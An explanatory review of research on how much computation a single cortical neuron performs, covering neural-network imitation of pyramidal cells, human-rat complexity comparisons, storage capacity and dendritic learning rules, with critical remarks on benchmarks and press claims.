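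The tissue adds uncertainty. Surgeons remove it only from people who are ill, and many epilepsy patients have spent years taking drugs that act on neurons. Yoon found consistently higher thresholds in cells from epilepsy patients than in cells from tumour patients, even though doctors had judged both groups' samples healthy. The mix of patients could therefore shift the result of an experiment on eight or nine cells. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, also cites a study that found that these dendritic operations are much the same in humans and rodents, and calls for more research before drawing a general conclusion.

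## How large an artificial network is needed to imitate one neuron

One way to measure the complexity of what a neuron does is to find how large an artificial network must be to learn to imitate it. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel found that imitating a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell requires a network with at least two layers. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes these as a hidden layer, which sits between the input and the output layer, and the output layer itself. The hidden layer's units have S-shaped response curves and correspond to the cell's dendrites, while the output layer corresponds to the threshold at the cell body. A year later, recordings from rat dendrites supported the two-layer formula, which has the same form as this network.

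Early studies of this kind tried to match a cell's average firing rate. Matching the timing of each spike is harder. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) found this in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, where they simulated a pyramidal cell of the hippocampus with 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs, patterned on those of an animal running around a circular track. With ordinary spikes switched off, a two-layer model accounted for 96% of the variation in voltage at the cell body. But it missed small voltage bumps caused by brief dendritic spikes that depend on sodium channels, and these bumps strongly influenced exactly when the cell fired. Predicting them well required subunits whose response depends on their own recent activity. The same cell can therefore look simple or complex depending on whether the network has to match its voltage or its spike timing.

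### Imitating a cell millisecond by millisecond

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to predict, to within a millisecond, every spike of a compartmental model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell. The model, published by Etay Hay and colleagues in 2011, includes twelve kinds of ion channel in its dendrites and can produce calcium spikes. The comparison used no recordings from living cells, so the results show how hard this model is to imitate, and they apply to real neurons only as far as the model does.

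The researchers placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each of about 640 segments of the dendritic tree, which gave the cell 1,278 input channels. They then fed it random spikes, varying the average rate over periods of between 10 milliseconds and 1 second to cover a wide range of conditions. At the top of the range, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second. The cell fired about once a second on average.

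The researchers divided time into 1-millisecond bins, each containing either a spike or no spike. For each bin, the artificial network received the input spikes from a preceding stretch of time and had to predict whether the cell fired and the voltage at its cell body. The researchers trained the network by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, then tested it on simulations not used in training.

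The first test of the method used a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit, given the previous 80 milliseconds of input, predicted the neuron's spikes with an AUC of 0.9971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every time bin with a spike scores higher than every bin without one. The learned weights agreed with how the neuron was already known to work. They were positive for excitatory inputs and negative for inhibitory ones, and they shrank exponentially for older inputs, at a rate that matched the neuron's membrane time constant.

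The layer 5 cell was much harder to imitate. Ordinary networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, failed at every width and depth the researchers tried. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, in which each unit applies the same weights at every moment and each layer combines the previous layer's outputs over a stretch of time. The preprint's final network had seven layers of 128 units. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed and that the network also did well on inputs very different from its training data.

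When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors and left only AMPA receptors at the excitatory synapses, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate the neuron. They increased the input to make up for the lost current, so the cell still fired about once a second.

| Neuron model | Artificial network that imitates it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 |
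| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Full layer 5 cell | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.9911 |

Most of the extra depth therefore depends on the NMDA receptor, but a single branch with these receptors does not need a deep network. Beniaguev and colleagues simulated nine synapses on one branch of a mouse cell and predicted their effect on the cell body's voltage using a network with one hidden layer of four units. One of the four units responded most strongly when the synapses were active in order from the branch's tip towards the cell body, the order that also produced the larger response in Branco, Clark and Häusser's brain slices. A deep network seems to become necessary when many such branches interact in one tree.

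The often quoted figure of about 1,000 artificial units per neuron comes from multiplying layers by width. Five layers of 128 units make 640, seven make 896 and eight make 1,024. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre where the work was done, gives 600 to 900. Counting units understates the network's size, because each unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every input channel at every millisecond it covers. If the first layer has 128 units and covers 1,278 channels for 50 milliseconds, it has about 8.2 million weights. The whole network has around 10 million adjustable parameters, about as many as nearly 8,000 plain artificial units with 1,278 inputs and 1,279 parameters each.

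Although the network is large, it runs several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model, which has to solve thousands of equations at every step. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) trained artificial networks as fast substitutes for detailed neuron models in simulations of brain circuits.

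Beniaguev and colleagues give two caveats to their result. First, the network's size is only an upper bound. They tried two kinds of network, and training may have missed smaller solutions even among those, so a much smaller network might imitate the neuron equally well.

Their other caveat is that a neuron in a brain learns largely by changing the strengths of its synapses, which correspond only to the artificial network's input layer. The later layers represent the fixed machinery of the cell. In a network that imitated a whole cortex this way, most of the weights could not change independently, so the cortex is not equivalent to an ordinary deep network with a thousand times as many units as it has neurons. The experiment also gave every excitatory synapse the same strength, so it measured how large a network is needed to imitate the cell, not the range of functions the cell can compute.

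### What "99% accurate" means

Quanta Magazine reported that the network matched the neuron with 99% accuracy. This figure corresponds to the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bin with a spike gets a higher score from the network than a randomly chosen bin without one. It is not the percentage of spikes the network predicted. The simulated cell fires about once a second, so each second has about one bin with a spike and 999 without. If the bin with the spike scores higher than 99.11% of the empty bins, about nine empty bins in that second still score higher.

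To turn the network's scores into predicted spikes, the researchers chose a threshold at which it wrongly reports a spike in 0.2% of the empty bins. With one true spike and 999 empty one-millisecond bins per second, that produces about two false spikes for each true one. Even if the network catches every true spike, only about a third of its predicted spikes are in the right millisecond. A program that never predicts a spike would get 99.9% of the bins right.

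If the network predicts a spike 1 millisecond late, this way of counting records one miss and one false alarm, although the prediction would be good enough for many purposes. Beniaguev and colleagues point this out and therefore also compared the two spike trains at small shifts in time. Some of the two false spikes per second may well be near misses.

A high AUC can also hide differences between models, so two networks that both score 0.991 may differ considerably in how well they reproduce a neuron's spikes. Kim and colleagues predicted spikes from the cell body's voltage, with and without the contribution of dendritic sodium spikes. Including that contribution clearly improved both the share of predicted spikes that were real and the share of real spikes that were predicted. A measure based on the same curve as the AUC showed no difference, because time bins without spikes dominated it.

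### Comparing human and rat neurons

Instead of looking for the smallest network that succeeds, one can give every neuron the same network and measure how badly it does. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint from 2025 that appeared in the journal PNAS in July 2026 under a new title, used a fixed network of three layers with 128 units each. They call their measure the Functional Complexity Index, or FCI:

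FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(100)

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, 0.99 gives 0.5, and 0.9 gives 1. Neurons that are harder to imitate get higher values.

The researchers modeled 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells, with three cells per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. They adjusted the input so that each model fired once a second, because differences in firing rate could have affected the index. The human cells averaged 0.38 on the index and the rat cells 0.22. The individual values in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page for the published paper, range from 0.31 to 0.43 for the human cells and from 0.19 to 0.25 for the rat cells, so the two groups do not overlap.

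The index is logarithmic, so a 70% higher value does not mean that a human neuron is 70% more complex. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.9942 for human cells and 0.9972 for rat cells. The network therefore ranks a bin with a spike below an empty bin in about 0.58% of pairs for a typical human cell and 0.28% for a typical rat cell. The error rate is about twice as high for the human cell, but that does not show that the cell has twice the computing power.

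Aizenbud and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the dendrites and to the synapses. Of 58 features of shape, total dendritic surface area predicted the index best, accounting for 74% of its variation. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81%, and the best set of four features reached 88%. Cells also scored higher when more of their dendritic length lay between forks and less in the first and last stretches of the tree. This layout may let regions of the tree work more independently.

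These percentages need some caution because the researchers chose the best combinations from 58 features and had only 24 cells. They also report that 23 features explain the index completely, but this is not evidence about neurons, since a linear formula with 23 independent features and a constant can fit any 24 numbers exactly. The finding about surface area is more credible because it relies on a single feature.

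To separate the effect of synapses from that of shape, the researchers gave all 24 cells rat synapses. The human cells still scored higher on average, but by a smaller margin. Human synapses raised the index in cells of both species. In the models, human synapses have a larger conductance than rat synapses, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Changing only one property raised the index just slightly, so most of the effect came from having both.

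The human synapse values come from Eyal and colleagues, so this part of the explanation depends on how easily human dendrites produce NMDA spikes, which is still unsettled. If the modelled human receptors respond too steeply to voltage, the index overstates the gap between the species. The dendrites in all 24 models were passive apart from their synapses, so dendritic calcium spikes, including the kind that Gidon and colleagues recorded in human cells, play no part in the result.

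The index also depends on the network used for the comparison. A very powerful network would imitate every cell well and make them all look alike, while a very weak one would make even simple cells look complex. Aizenbud and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with networks of two and seven layers and got nearly the same ranking of cells. Scores also vary with the network's random starting weights. According to *FCI neuron TCNs*, one rat layer 5 cell scored 0.25, 0.27 or 0.31 in three training runs, and the paper reports the lowest of the three scores for each cell. The gap between the species, 0.16, is much larger than this spread. The preprint's finding that layer 5 cells are more complex than layer 2/3 cells in rats is less certain, because the average difference is only about 0.04. In humans, by contrast, layer 2/3 cells scored higher than those in layers 4 and 5.

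The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, claims much more than these results show. It compares human neurons with those of "other mammals", although the study included only rats. It gives distinguishing cats from dogs in images as an example of what such a neuron can compute, but the study did not test any neuron on a task like that. The release also assumes that a neuron is more powerful the harder it is to imitate, which critics of this research reject.

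### A much smaller network for the same cell

The figure of 10 million parameters was only an upper bound. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same layer 5 cell with a few thousand parameters, using the data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released.

Their ELM neuron keeps a running summary of its past in a set of memory units. At each step, every input leaves a trace that fades with time. A small network with one hidden layer takes these traces and the current contents of the memory, and proposes a new value for each memory unit. The unit then moves part of the way towards the proposal. In simplified form, the update is

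m_new = κ × m_old + (1 − κ) × proposal, with κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the length of a step and τ is the unit's own time constant, which training can adjust. If τ is 25 milliseconds and each step is 1 millisecond, κ is 0.96, so the unit keeps 96% of its old value at each step and about 37% after 25 steps. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

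The ELM neuron suits the problem better than the convolutional network because it carries its state forward in time, as a real neuron does in its voltages and channels. A convolutional network has no memory, so at every moment it has to work out the cell's state again from the recent input, with separate weights for each millisecond of the past.

The ELM neuron needed about 53,000 parameters to reach an AUC of 0.991, which Beniaguev and colleagues had treated as a good fit. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, an older kind of network that also has memory, needed about 266,000. Spieler and colleagues then built a version of the ELM neuron that first adds up the inputs in groups of neighbouring synapses, roughly as a dendritic branch would. This version reached the same AUC with 8,104 parameters, and a variant with 45 overlapping groups of 65 inputs each reached it with 5,329.

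A plain artificial unit with 1,278 inputs has 1,279 parameters. Measured in parameters, the network needed to imitate the same cell therefore shrank from nearly 8,000 times the size of one unit to about four times. The network's size evidently depends as much on how well its design suits a neuron as on the neuron itself.

The smallest versions have an advantage because they use the fact that neighbouring inputs in the data usually sit next to each other on the dendrite. Their predictions got worse when the researchers ignored this arrangement. The AUC is also not sensitive enough to show that two networks imitate the cell equally well. Spieler and colleagues note that differences in quality are easier to see in how many true spikes a network detects at a low false-alarm rate.

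The layer 5 cell is still far from a point neuron in these experiments. Imitating it accurately took between 10 and 20 memory units, more than standard simplified neuron models have, and predictions became much worse without the hidden layer. Time constants of around 25 milliseconds worked well. Since simple addition within each group was good enough, the result resembles the two-layer model from 2003 with memory added.

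Spieler and colleagues also trained larger ELM neurons on tasks other than imitating a cell. In one, the model received two spoken digits, encoded as spikes in 700 channels, and had to output their sum. An ELM neuron with 186,000 parameters did better than an LSTM with 956,000, especially when the recording was cut into many short steps and the model had to retain the first digit for longer.

They then used the Long Range Arena, a set of benchmark tasks with very long inputs. Its hardest task is Pathfinder-X, in which a model receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels as a sequence of about 16,000 values and has to decide whether a path connects two dots. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Mega is a many-layered network designed for long sequences.

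| Task | ELM neuron | Transformer | Mega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 49.6 | 42.4 | 90.4 |
| Pathfinder | 71.2 | 71.4 | 96.0 |
| Pathfinder-X | 77.3 | failed | 98.0 |
| ListOps | 46.8 | 36.4 | 63.1 |
| Text | 80.3 | 64.3 | 90.4 |
| Retrieval | 84.9 | 57.5 | 91.3 |
| Parameters | 100,000–200,000 | about 600,000 | about 600,000 |

The ELM neuron beat the transformer on five of the six tasks, but the transformer was tiny by today's standards, and a third model, Mega, beat both on all six. The results are also weak evidence of what a living neuron can do. For these tasks, the ELM neuron had 150 memory units instead of 10 to 20, with time constants that the researchers set according to the length of the task. It learned by backpropagation through time, which sends error signals backwards through every earlier step. Few researchers think a neuron could use this method. Spieler and colleagues warn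 against drawing direct conclusions about the learning abilities of biological neurons.

### Does hard to imitate mean powerful?

St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, concluded from the original study that people had probably underestimated the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks, possibly by a factor of up to about 1,000. In the online discussion that the post started, several people questioned whether being hard to imitate makes a neuron computationally powerful.

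The study measured how many artificial units it takes to imitate one neuron. Geoffrey Irving, an AI researcher, pointed out that nobody had measured how many neurons it takes to imitate one artificial unit. Both numbers can be large if each is poorly suited to imitating the other. For example, it takes many rectangular blocks to build a smooth wave and many smooth waves to build a rectangular block, though neither shape is more powerful. Irving wasn't sure how much of the factor of 1,000 this mismatch explains, but thought it could easily account for a factor of ten.

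A rough calculation shows why the reverse number, the number of neurons needed to imitate one artificial unit, might be large. An artificial unit passes on an exact value, such as 0.70. Suppose that neurons pass on a value through their firing rate, and that each fires at random about ten times a second. In a tenth of a second, each neuron fires once on average, and the random error in the total count for N neurons is about 1/√N of the total. Getting the error down to 1% therefore takes about 10,000 neurons. Far fewer would be enough if the neurons used precise spike times, and a single neuron might be enough to imitate a unit with a few inputs and a yes-or-no output. The answer to Irving's question therefore depends heavily on which artificial unit the neurons have to imitate and how precisely.

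Irving also objected that the study covers only one neuron. Imitating a large group might take less computation per neuron. If a thousand neurons affect the rest of the brain only through their combined firing rate, many of the errors in imitating each one will cancel out, and a simple unit per neuron could be good enough. In a circuit where the exact time of one spike changes everything that follows, small errors could build up instead, and each neuron might need just as much computation as it does alone. The original study provides no evidence on this because it looked at a neuron in isolation.

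St Jules accepted both objections and added them to the post. In the discussion that followed, St Jules suggested that a biological neuron might be equivalent to about ten artificial units, but described this as a guess. The ELM neuron, published two years later, supports the doubts about the original number, since changing the design of the imitating network greatly reduced it.

Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain's algorithms mean for AI, questioned whether the brain uses this complexity. He compared the neuron to a transistor in a computer chip. Even a first approximation of a real transistor takes three equations with 22 parameters. But the chip uses the transistor as an on-off switch, so someone who wanted to understand or copy the chip's calculations could ignore nearly all of those parameters. Similarly, much of what makes a neuron hard to imitate could be a by-product of its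 being a living cell.

The comparison with transistors shows that complexity can be useless, but not that a neuron's complexity is useless. Engineers design chips so that the details of each transistor don't affect the result, while evolution follows no such rule and may have put some of a neuron's details to use. Byrnes thought his claim very likely to hold for the parts of the brain behind human intelligence, mainly the cortex and the thalamus, but less likely for a microscopic worm, which has so few neurons that it may need every quirk of each one. He also noted that the compartmental model omits some things, such as lasting changes in which genes a neuron uses. The published number could therefore be too low for imitating a real neuron and still be far too high as a measure of what the neuron contributes to thought.

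Another participant used a falling leaf to make the same point as the kitchen tap example. Predicting exactly where a leaf will land takes an enormous amount of calculation, so if the calculation needed to simulate something were equal to its computing power, a leaf would be more powerful than a laptop.

St Jules replied that a neuron's power lies in the variety of functions it can compute with a given number of inputs. The participant who had brought up the leaf took this to mean that a leaf has no other uses as a computer, whereas a neuron's synapses can turn it into something like an AND gate, an OR gate or a more complicated device, and St Jules agreed. This variety is the right thing to measure, but neither Beniaguev and colleagues nor Aizenbud and colleagues measured it, because they never varied synapse strengths to see what else a cell could compute.

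By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed that the study was weak evidence that neurons are computationally powerful. If one artificial unit had been enough to imitate the cell, then the cell could not be doing much more than a unit does. The study showed that one unit was not enough for the modelled cell, but it could not show much more, because almost everything in biology is hard to simulate, whether or not it computes anything useful.

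A more direct test is to give a neuron a task, such as recognizing handwritten digits or sequences of sounds. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested using their trained network to search for ways of making the neuron do this, since the network behaves like the neuron and is easy to train. Researchers could then check whether the neuron itself can do the task.

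## What a single neuron can be trained to compute

Training a neuron on a task measures the range of functions it can compute more directly than training an artificial network to imitate it does. The experimenter chooses an input-output function in advance and looks for synapse strengths that make the neuron compute it. A kitchen tap fails this test however hard its flow is to simulate, because no adjustment of the washer makes it compute parity. The result also doesn't depend on how well an artificial network's design suits a neuron.

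Training gives a lower bound on what the neuron can compute, because another training method might find better synapse strengths. A high score means little if a much simpler device could also achieve it, so every result needs a baseline.

### How many patterns a neuron can store

Theorists can measure functional range without picking a particular task. They take P random input patterns, label each one "fire" or "stay silent" by coin toss, and ask whether any setting of the weights reproduces all the labels. The capacity is the largest number of patterns per weight for which such a setting usually exists.

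Thomas Cover worked out the answer for a threshold unit in 1965. If no patterns happen to line up in a special way, a unit with N weights can label P of them in

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)]

different ways, where "P−1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from P−1. A unit with two inputs has three weights if the bias counts as one, and there are four possible input patterns. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which are the fourteen functions left after excluding XOR and its negation.

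Since P patterns have 2^P possible labellings, the chance that a unit can reproduce a random one is C(P, N)/2^P. This is exactly one half when P is twice N. For large numbers, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes on the result, gives the approximation

C(P, N)/2^P ≈ ½ [1 + erf(N√(2/P) − √(P/2))]

where erf is the error function from statistics. With 1,000 weights, the chance is about 99% for 1,900 patterns and 1.5% for 2,100. A threshold unit can therefore store about two random patterns per weight, and it fails abruptly beyond that.

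Real synapses are more constrained because an excitatory synapse cannot become inhibitory. Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues note in *Impact of Dendritic Nonlinearities on the Computational Capabilities of Neurons* (2025) that a threshold unit with no negative weights stores only one pattern per weight when half the inputs are active and half the labels are "fire".

Dendritic branches that process their inputs locally can raise a neuron's capacity, partly because the neuron's output then depends on which inputs share a branch. Suppose a neuron has twenty inputs of equal strength and ten branches with room for two synapses each. If it adds up all its inputs, it computes the same function however they are arranged. But if it fires whenever both inputs on at least one branch are active, each of the roughly 655 million ways to pair the inputs produces a different function.

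In the 1999 conference paper *Memory Capacity of Linear vs. Nonlinear Models of Dendritic Integration*, Poirazi and Mel estimated how much nonlinear dendrites increase a neuron's memory capacity. They compared a cell that sums all its inputs before applying one threshold with a cell of the same size that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each dendritic compartment. For a cell of realistic size, the nonlinear version could store more than ten times as much. The gain was largest with many small compartments, and they confirmed the advantage by training both kinds of model on random patterns.

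Lauditi and colleagues calculated the capacity of a more realistic model and compared it with that of a linear neuron with the same number of synapses. Each branch of the model adds up its inputs and passes the total through a curve fitted to Polsky, Mel and Schiller's recordings. The curve rises in proportion to the input at first, then steeply, and then levels off. The cell body adds the branch outputs and applies a threshold. Excitatory weights cannot be negative, and inhibition is a fixed amount subtracted in each branch and at the cell body.

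The gain depends strongly on inhibition in the branches. With almost none, the branches respond in proportion to their input, and the model stores no more patterns than a linear neuron. With more inhibition, the net input to a branch varies over a wider range and reaches the steep and flat parts of its response curve. The calculated capacity then grows well beyond one pattern per weight.

This calculation assumes a very large number of branches and probably overestimates the true capacity. For a neuron with K branches, Lauditi and colleagues expect an upper limit of about 16√(ln K)/π patterns per weight. The limit rises slowly, from about 11 for 100 branches to 13 for 1,000. A cell with 10,000 synapses on 100 branches could store at most about 110,000 random patterns, compared with 10,000 for a linear neuron under the same restriction on its weights. The advantage per synapse is substantial,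 but an artificial network can also increase its capacity by using more weights.

The theory also predicts that the branched model will have many synapses with zero strength near its maximum capacity, and experimenters do find many such silent synapses in the cortex. But a linear neuron with non-negative weights would also have many silent synapses if its answers had to withstand some noise, so silent synapses alone cannot show which model is right.

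### Tree-shaped networks on image tasks

Random patterns test only memory. In *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (2020; journal version 2021), Jones and Kording trained artificial networks shaped like dendritic trees to test whether branches help a neuron classify images it has not seen before. MNIST is a widely used collection of handwritten digits. An image of 1,024 pixels enters at the tips of the tree, where each of 512 nodes combines two pixels. Each later layer has half as many nodes, each combining two outputs from the layer before, until a single node remains. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01.

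An axon often makes several synapses on the same target cell, about four on average according to a study that Jones and Kording cite. To represent this, they gave the model up to 32 trees, which all received the same image and met at the cell body.

The researchers used seven image collections and chose from each the two classes that were hardest to separate with a linear method, such as handwritten 3s and 5s. They compared the trees with a linear classifier and with ordinary two-layer networks that had about as many parameters. A network with two hidden units is about the size of one tree, and one with 64 is about the size of 32 trees. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

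| Image collection | Linear | 1 tree | 32 trees | 2 hidden units | 64 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 87.5 | 92.2 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 67.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| EMNIST (letters) | 58.2 | 85.2 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 67.9 | 80.4 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 52.5 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
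| SVHN (house numbers) | 51.9 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 77.9 |
| USPS (digits) | 83.6 | 82.2 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.7 |

A single tree beat the linear classifier on six of the seven collections, and 32 trees did better than one on all of them. However, the linear baseline may be too weak, so part of the trees' advantage over it may come from the method used to fit it rather than from their branches. Jones and Kording used linear discriminant analysis instead of training an artificial unit in the same way as the trees. This statistical method works badly when there are few examples relative to the number of inputs, and each trial used only a tenth of the training images.

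The smallest ordinary network, with two hidden units and one output unit, did nearly as well as the whole model neuron. It scored within two percentage points of the neuron's 32 trees on every collection, with only about a thirtieth as many parameters. The trees' wiring limits their performance, because distant pixels can interact only after several layers have combined them with their neighbours. Putting the pixels in random order generally lowered the trees' scores.

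Jones and Kording claim in their abstract that such dendrites "can readily solve" problems including CIFAR-10. But their best tree model was only 57.8% accurate on the pair of classes they tested, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Their model also ignores some limits of real dendrites. Its weights can be negative anywhere in the tree, but a real branch cannot turn a current that raises the voltage into one that lowers it. In later simulations, the same two researchers added such biological constraints and found that performance did not suffer and might even improve.

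### Training a detailed model of a cell

Jones and Kording's trees have no ion channels and produce no spikes. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (Moldwin and Segev, 2020) applies the perceptron rule to a much more realistic neuron, the layer 5 compartmental model that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated. The rule strengthens active synapses when the cell wrongly stays silent and weakens them when it wrongly fires. In one task, the cell had to sort a list of patterns into two groups. In another, it had to tell two patterns apart after noise had switched some inputs on or off. It performed about as well as an artificial threshold unit.

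This could mean that dendrites add little to what a cell can compute, or that the rule doesn't use them. Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, point out that the rule implicitly treats synaptic effects as if they simply added up, so it cannot favour a group of synapses that become powerful only when they act together.

A newer method, TwinProp, can find such groups. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from the group that compared human and rat neurons, applies it to a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell. The method has three steps:

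1. The researchers train a surrogate network to predict the cell model's output to the millisecond.
2. They keep the surrogate fixed and feed it the inputs for a task through adjustable synapses. After each example, they compare the output with the correct answer and send the error backwards through the surrogate. This shows how to change each synapse's strength and its location on the dendrites.
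3. They copy the finished synapses into the compartmental model and test whether it can do the task.

The surrogate makes training practical because it quickly computes how a small change in any synapse would affect the output. The last step is essential because training could otherwise find synapses that work only because of the surrogate's errors.

After training, the cell model distinguished images of cats from images of dogs with about 80% accuracy. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron reached 55%, and a deep network, which served as an upper bound, reached 83%. The cell model scored 71% on spoken words, 99.4% on parity with four inputs and 91.2% on parity with ten. It also learned XOR and some randomly chosen yes-or-no functions. These results may explain why the university mentioned cats and dogs in its press release on the human-rat comparison a month later, but the preprint modeled a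 rat cell.

The apical and basal branches each computed part of the solution to XOR. XOR suits this division because it is true in two cases, and each set of branches could in principle detect one of them.

Removing NMDA receptors or other voltage-dependent mechanisms from the model markedly reduced its performance, as did collapsing its branching structure. More complex tasks engaged nonlinear responses across more of the dendritic tree. This supports the view that the cell's success depends on computation in its dendrites, not just on its large number of synapses. The evidence is stronger if the reduced cell is retrained on the task, because synapses tuned for the complete cell may stop working when a part is removed, even if other synapse strengths would let the reduced cell do the task.

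### What the parity scores show

The 99.4% on parity with four inputs looks less impressive next to what a simple threshold can do. Four inputs have sixteen possible patterns. Suppose a unit fires whenever at least three inputs are on.

| Inputs on | Number of patterns | Should it fire? | Does it fire? | Correct patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No | No | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | No | No | 6 |
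| 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | No | Yes | 0 |

The unit is right for 11 of the 16 patterns, or 68.75%, without computing parity. The integrate-and-fire neuron scored 68.8%, about what this threshold would give. Dendrites therefore raised accuracy from about 69% to 99%, not from the 50% that guessing would give.

Parity with ten inputs is a harder test. The best threshold on the number of active inputs classifies 638 of the 1,024 patterns correctly, or 62%, so a cell that scores 91% must be computing something other than such a threshold. This is good evidence that the modelled cell can compute a much wider range of functions than a point neuron.

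It is weaker evidence that the cell is powerful compared with an artificial network. An ordinary network can compute the parity of ten inputs without error with ten hidden threshold units and one output unit. The first hidden unit fires when at least one input is active, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds their signals with alternating plus and minus signs, which gives 1 for an odd number of active inputs and 0 for an even number. This network has 121 parameters, while a pyramidal cell has thousands of adjustable synapses.

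A single artificial unit can compute parity if its activation function is a cosine. With every weight set to π and no bias, it outputs −1 for an odd number of active inputs and 1 for an even number. Parity is hard for a threshold unit because the correct answer switches with each additional active input, while the unit's output can switch only once. A high score on parity shows that a device's response can rise and fall repeatedly, but it doesn't show that the device would be good at other tasks.

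The preprint describes pyramidal cells as "powerful, noise-robust, general-purpose analog computational units", but they are not general-purpose in the sense that one cell can learn any function of its inputs. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 2^20 possible patterns, about a million, and so 2^1,048,576 possible functions. Even if each of a cell's 10,000 synapses had a million distinguishable settings, the cell would have fewer than 2^200,000 combinations of settings. It could therefore compute only a tiny fraction of those functions, all of which a lookup table with twenty inputs can compute.

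In the image task, the cell receives the output of a model of early vision rather than raw pixels. That model may already do part of the recognition, although the integrate-and-fire neuron's 55% suggests that it doesn't make the task easy. Modern image networks can tell cats from dogs almost perfectly in ordinary photographs, so the upper bound of 83% probably reflects the limited information in the cell's input. The cell came close to that bound, but not to the best that artificial networks can do on the original images.

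Point neurons are the right baseline for testing whether dendrites help a single cell. A fair comparison between a cell and an artificial network requires a network that receives the same processed images and has as many adjustable parameters as the cell. Jones and Kording's trees looked impressive compared with a linear classifier but not with three artificial units, so the choice of baseline matters.

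All of TwinProp's results also come from a simulated cell. In 2026, Scientific American described a study as the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites can compute independently of the cell body. The separate activity observed in those dendrites supports one of the model's assumptions, but it doesn't show that a living cell could learn parity.

### Learning rules for a real dendrite

A neuron in a brain cannot train itself with TwinProp's method. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) reviews two reasons why backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, does not fit biology. Sending errors back to distant synapses requires information about connection strengths that those synapses do not have. The errors are also available only after the signal has passed through the network, when the neurons' activity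 may have changed.

A version of this problem arises even within one cell, because a synapse's effect on a spike depends on its location and on the activity of other synapses, including some on distant branches. Bicknell and Häusser asked whether local signals alone are enough to estimate a synapse's effect. They built a compartmental model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell from mouse visual cortex and placed 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses on it at random.

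They first calculated the exact answer. The voltages v in all the segments of the cell follow an equation of the form dv/dt = f(v, w), where w stands for the synapse strengths. Differentiating it with respect to the strength wᵢ of one synapse gives

d/dt (∂v/∂wᵢ) = ∂f/∂wᵢ + (∂f/∂v)(∂v/∂wᵢ)

plus terms for the channels that produce spikes. The first term on the right is the synapse's direct effect. The second describes how a change that has already occurred spreads through the tree and alters other currents. Solving these equations for every synapse gives its influence on the voltage at the cell body at each moment, but no synapse could carry out such a calculation.

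Two local quantities accounted for about 90% of the variation in the exact values: how long before the spike the synapse was active, and the voltage in its stretch of dendrite when the cell fired. Bicknell and Häusser tested this in simulations they had not used to fit the approximation. The local voltage is informative because it reflects the activity of neighbouring synapses. A synapse's influence was greatest when the local voltage was roughly between −40 and −30 millivolts, where NMDA receptors respond strongly to small changes.

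Bicknell and Häusser turned this approximation into a learning rule and trained the model cell to fire for some combinations of input patterns but not for others. A single threshold unit cannot solve this kind of task, which resembles the earlier examples with pairs of inputs. The model could tell patterns apart by which synapses were active, when they were active, or both. It learned the task by changing only the strengths of its synapses, which were placed at random and never moved. Dendritic computation can therefore work even if the brain's wiring doesn't happen to put the right inputs together.

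The rule still needs a teaching signal that indicates whether the cell should have fired, and the local signals determine only how much each synapse should change. The results also come from a simulation of a specific task and don't show that a cell could learn parity with ten inputs this way.

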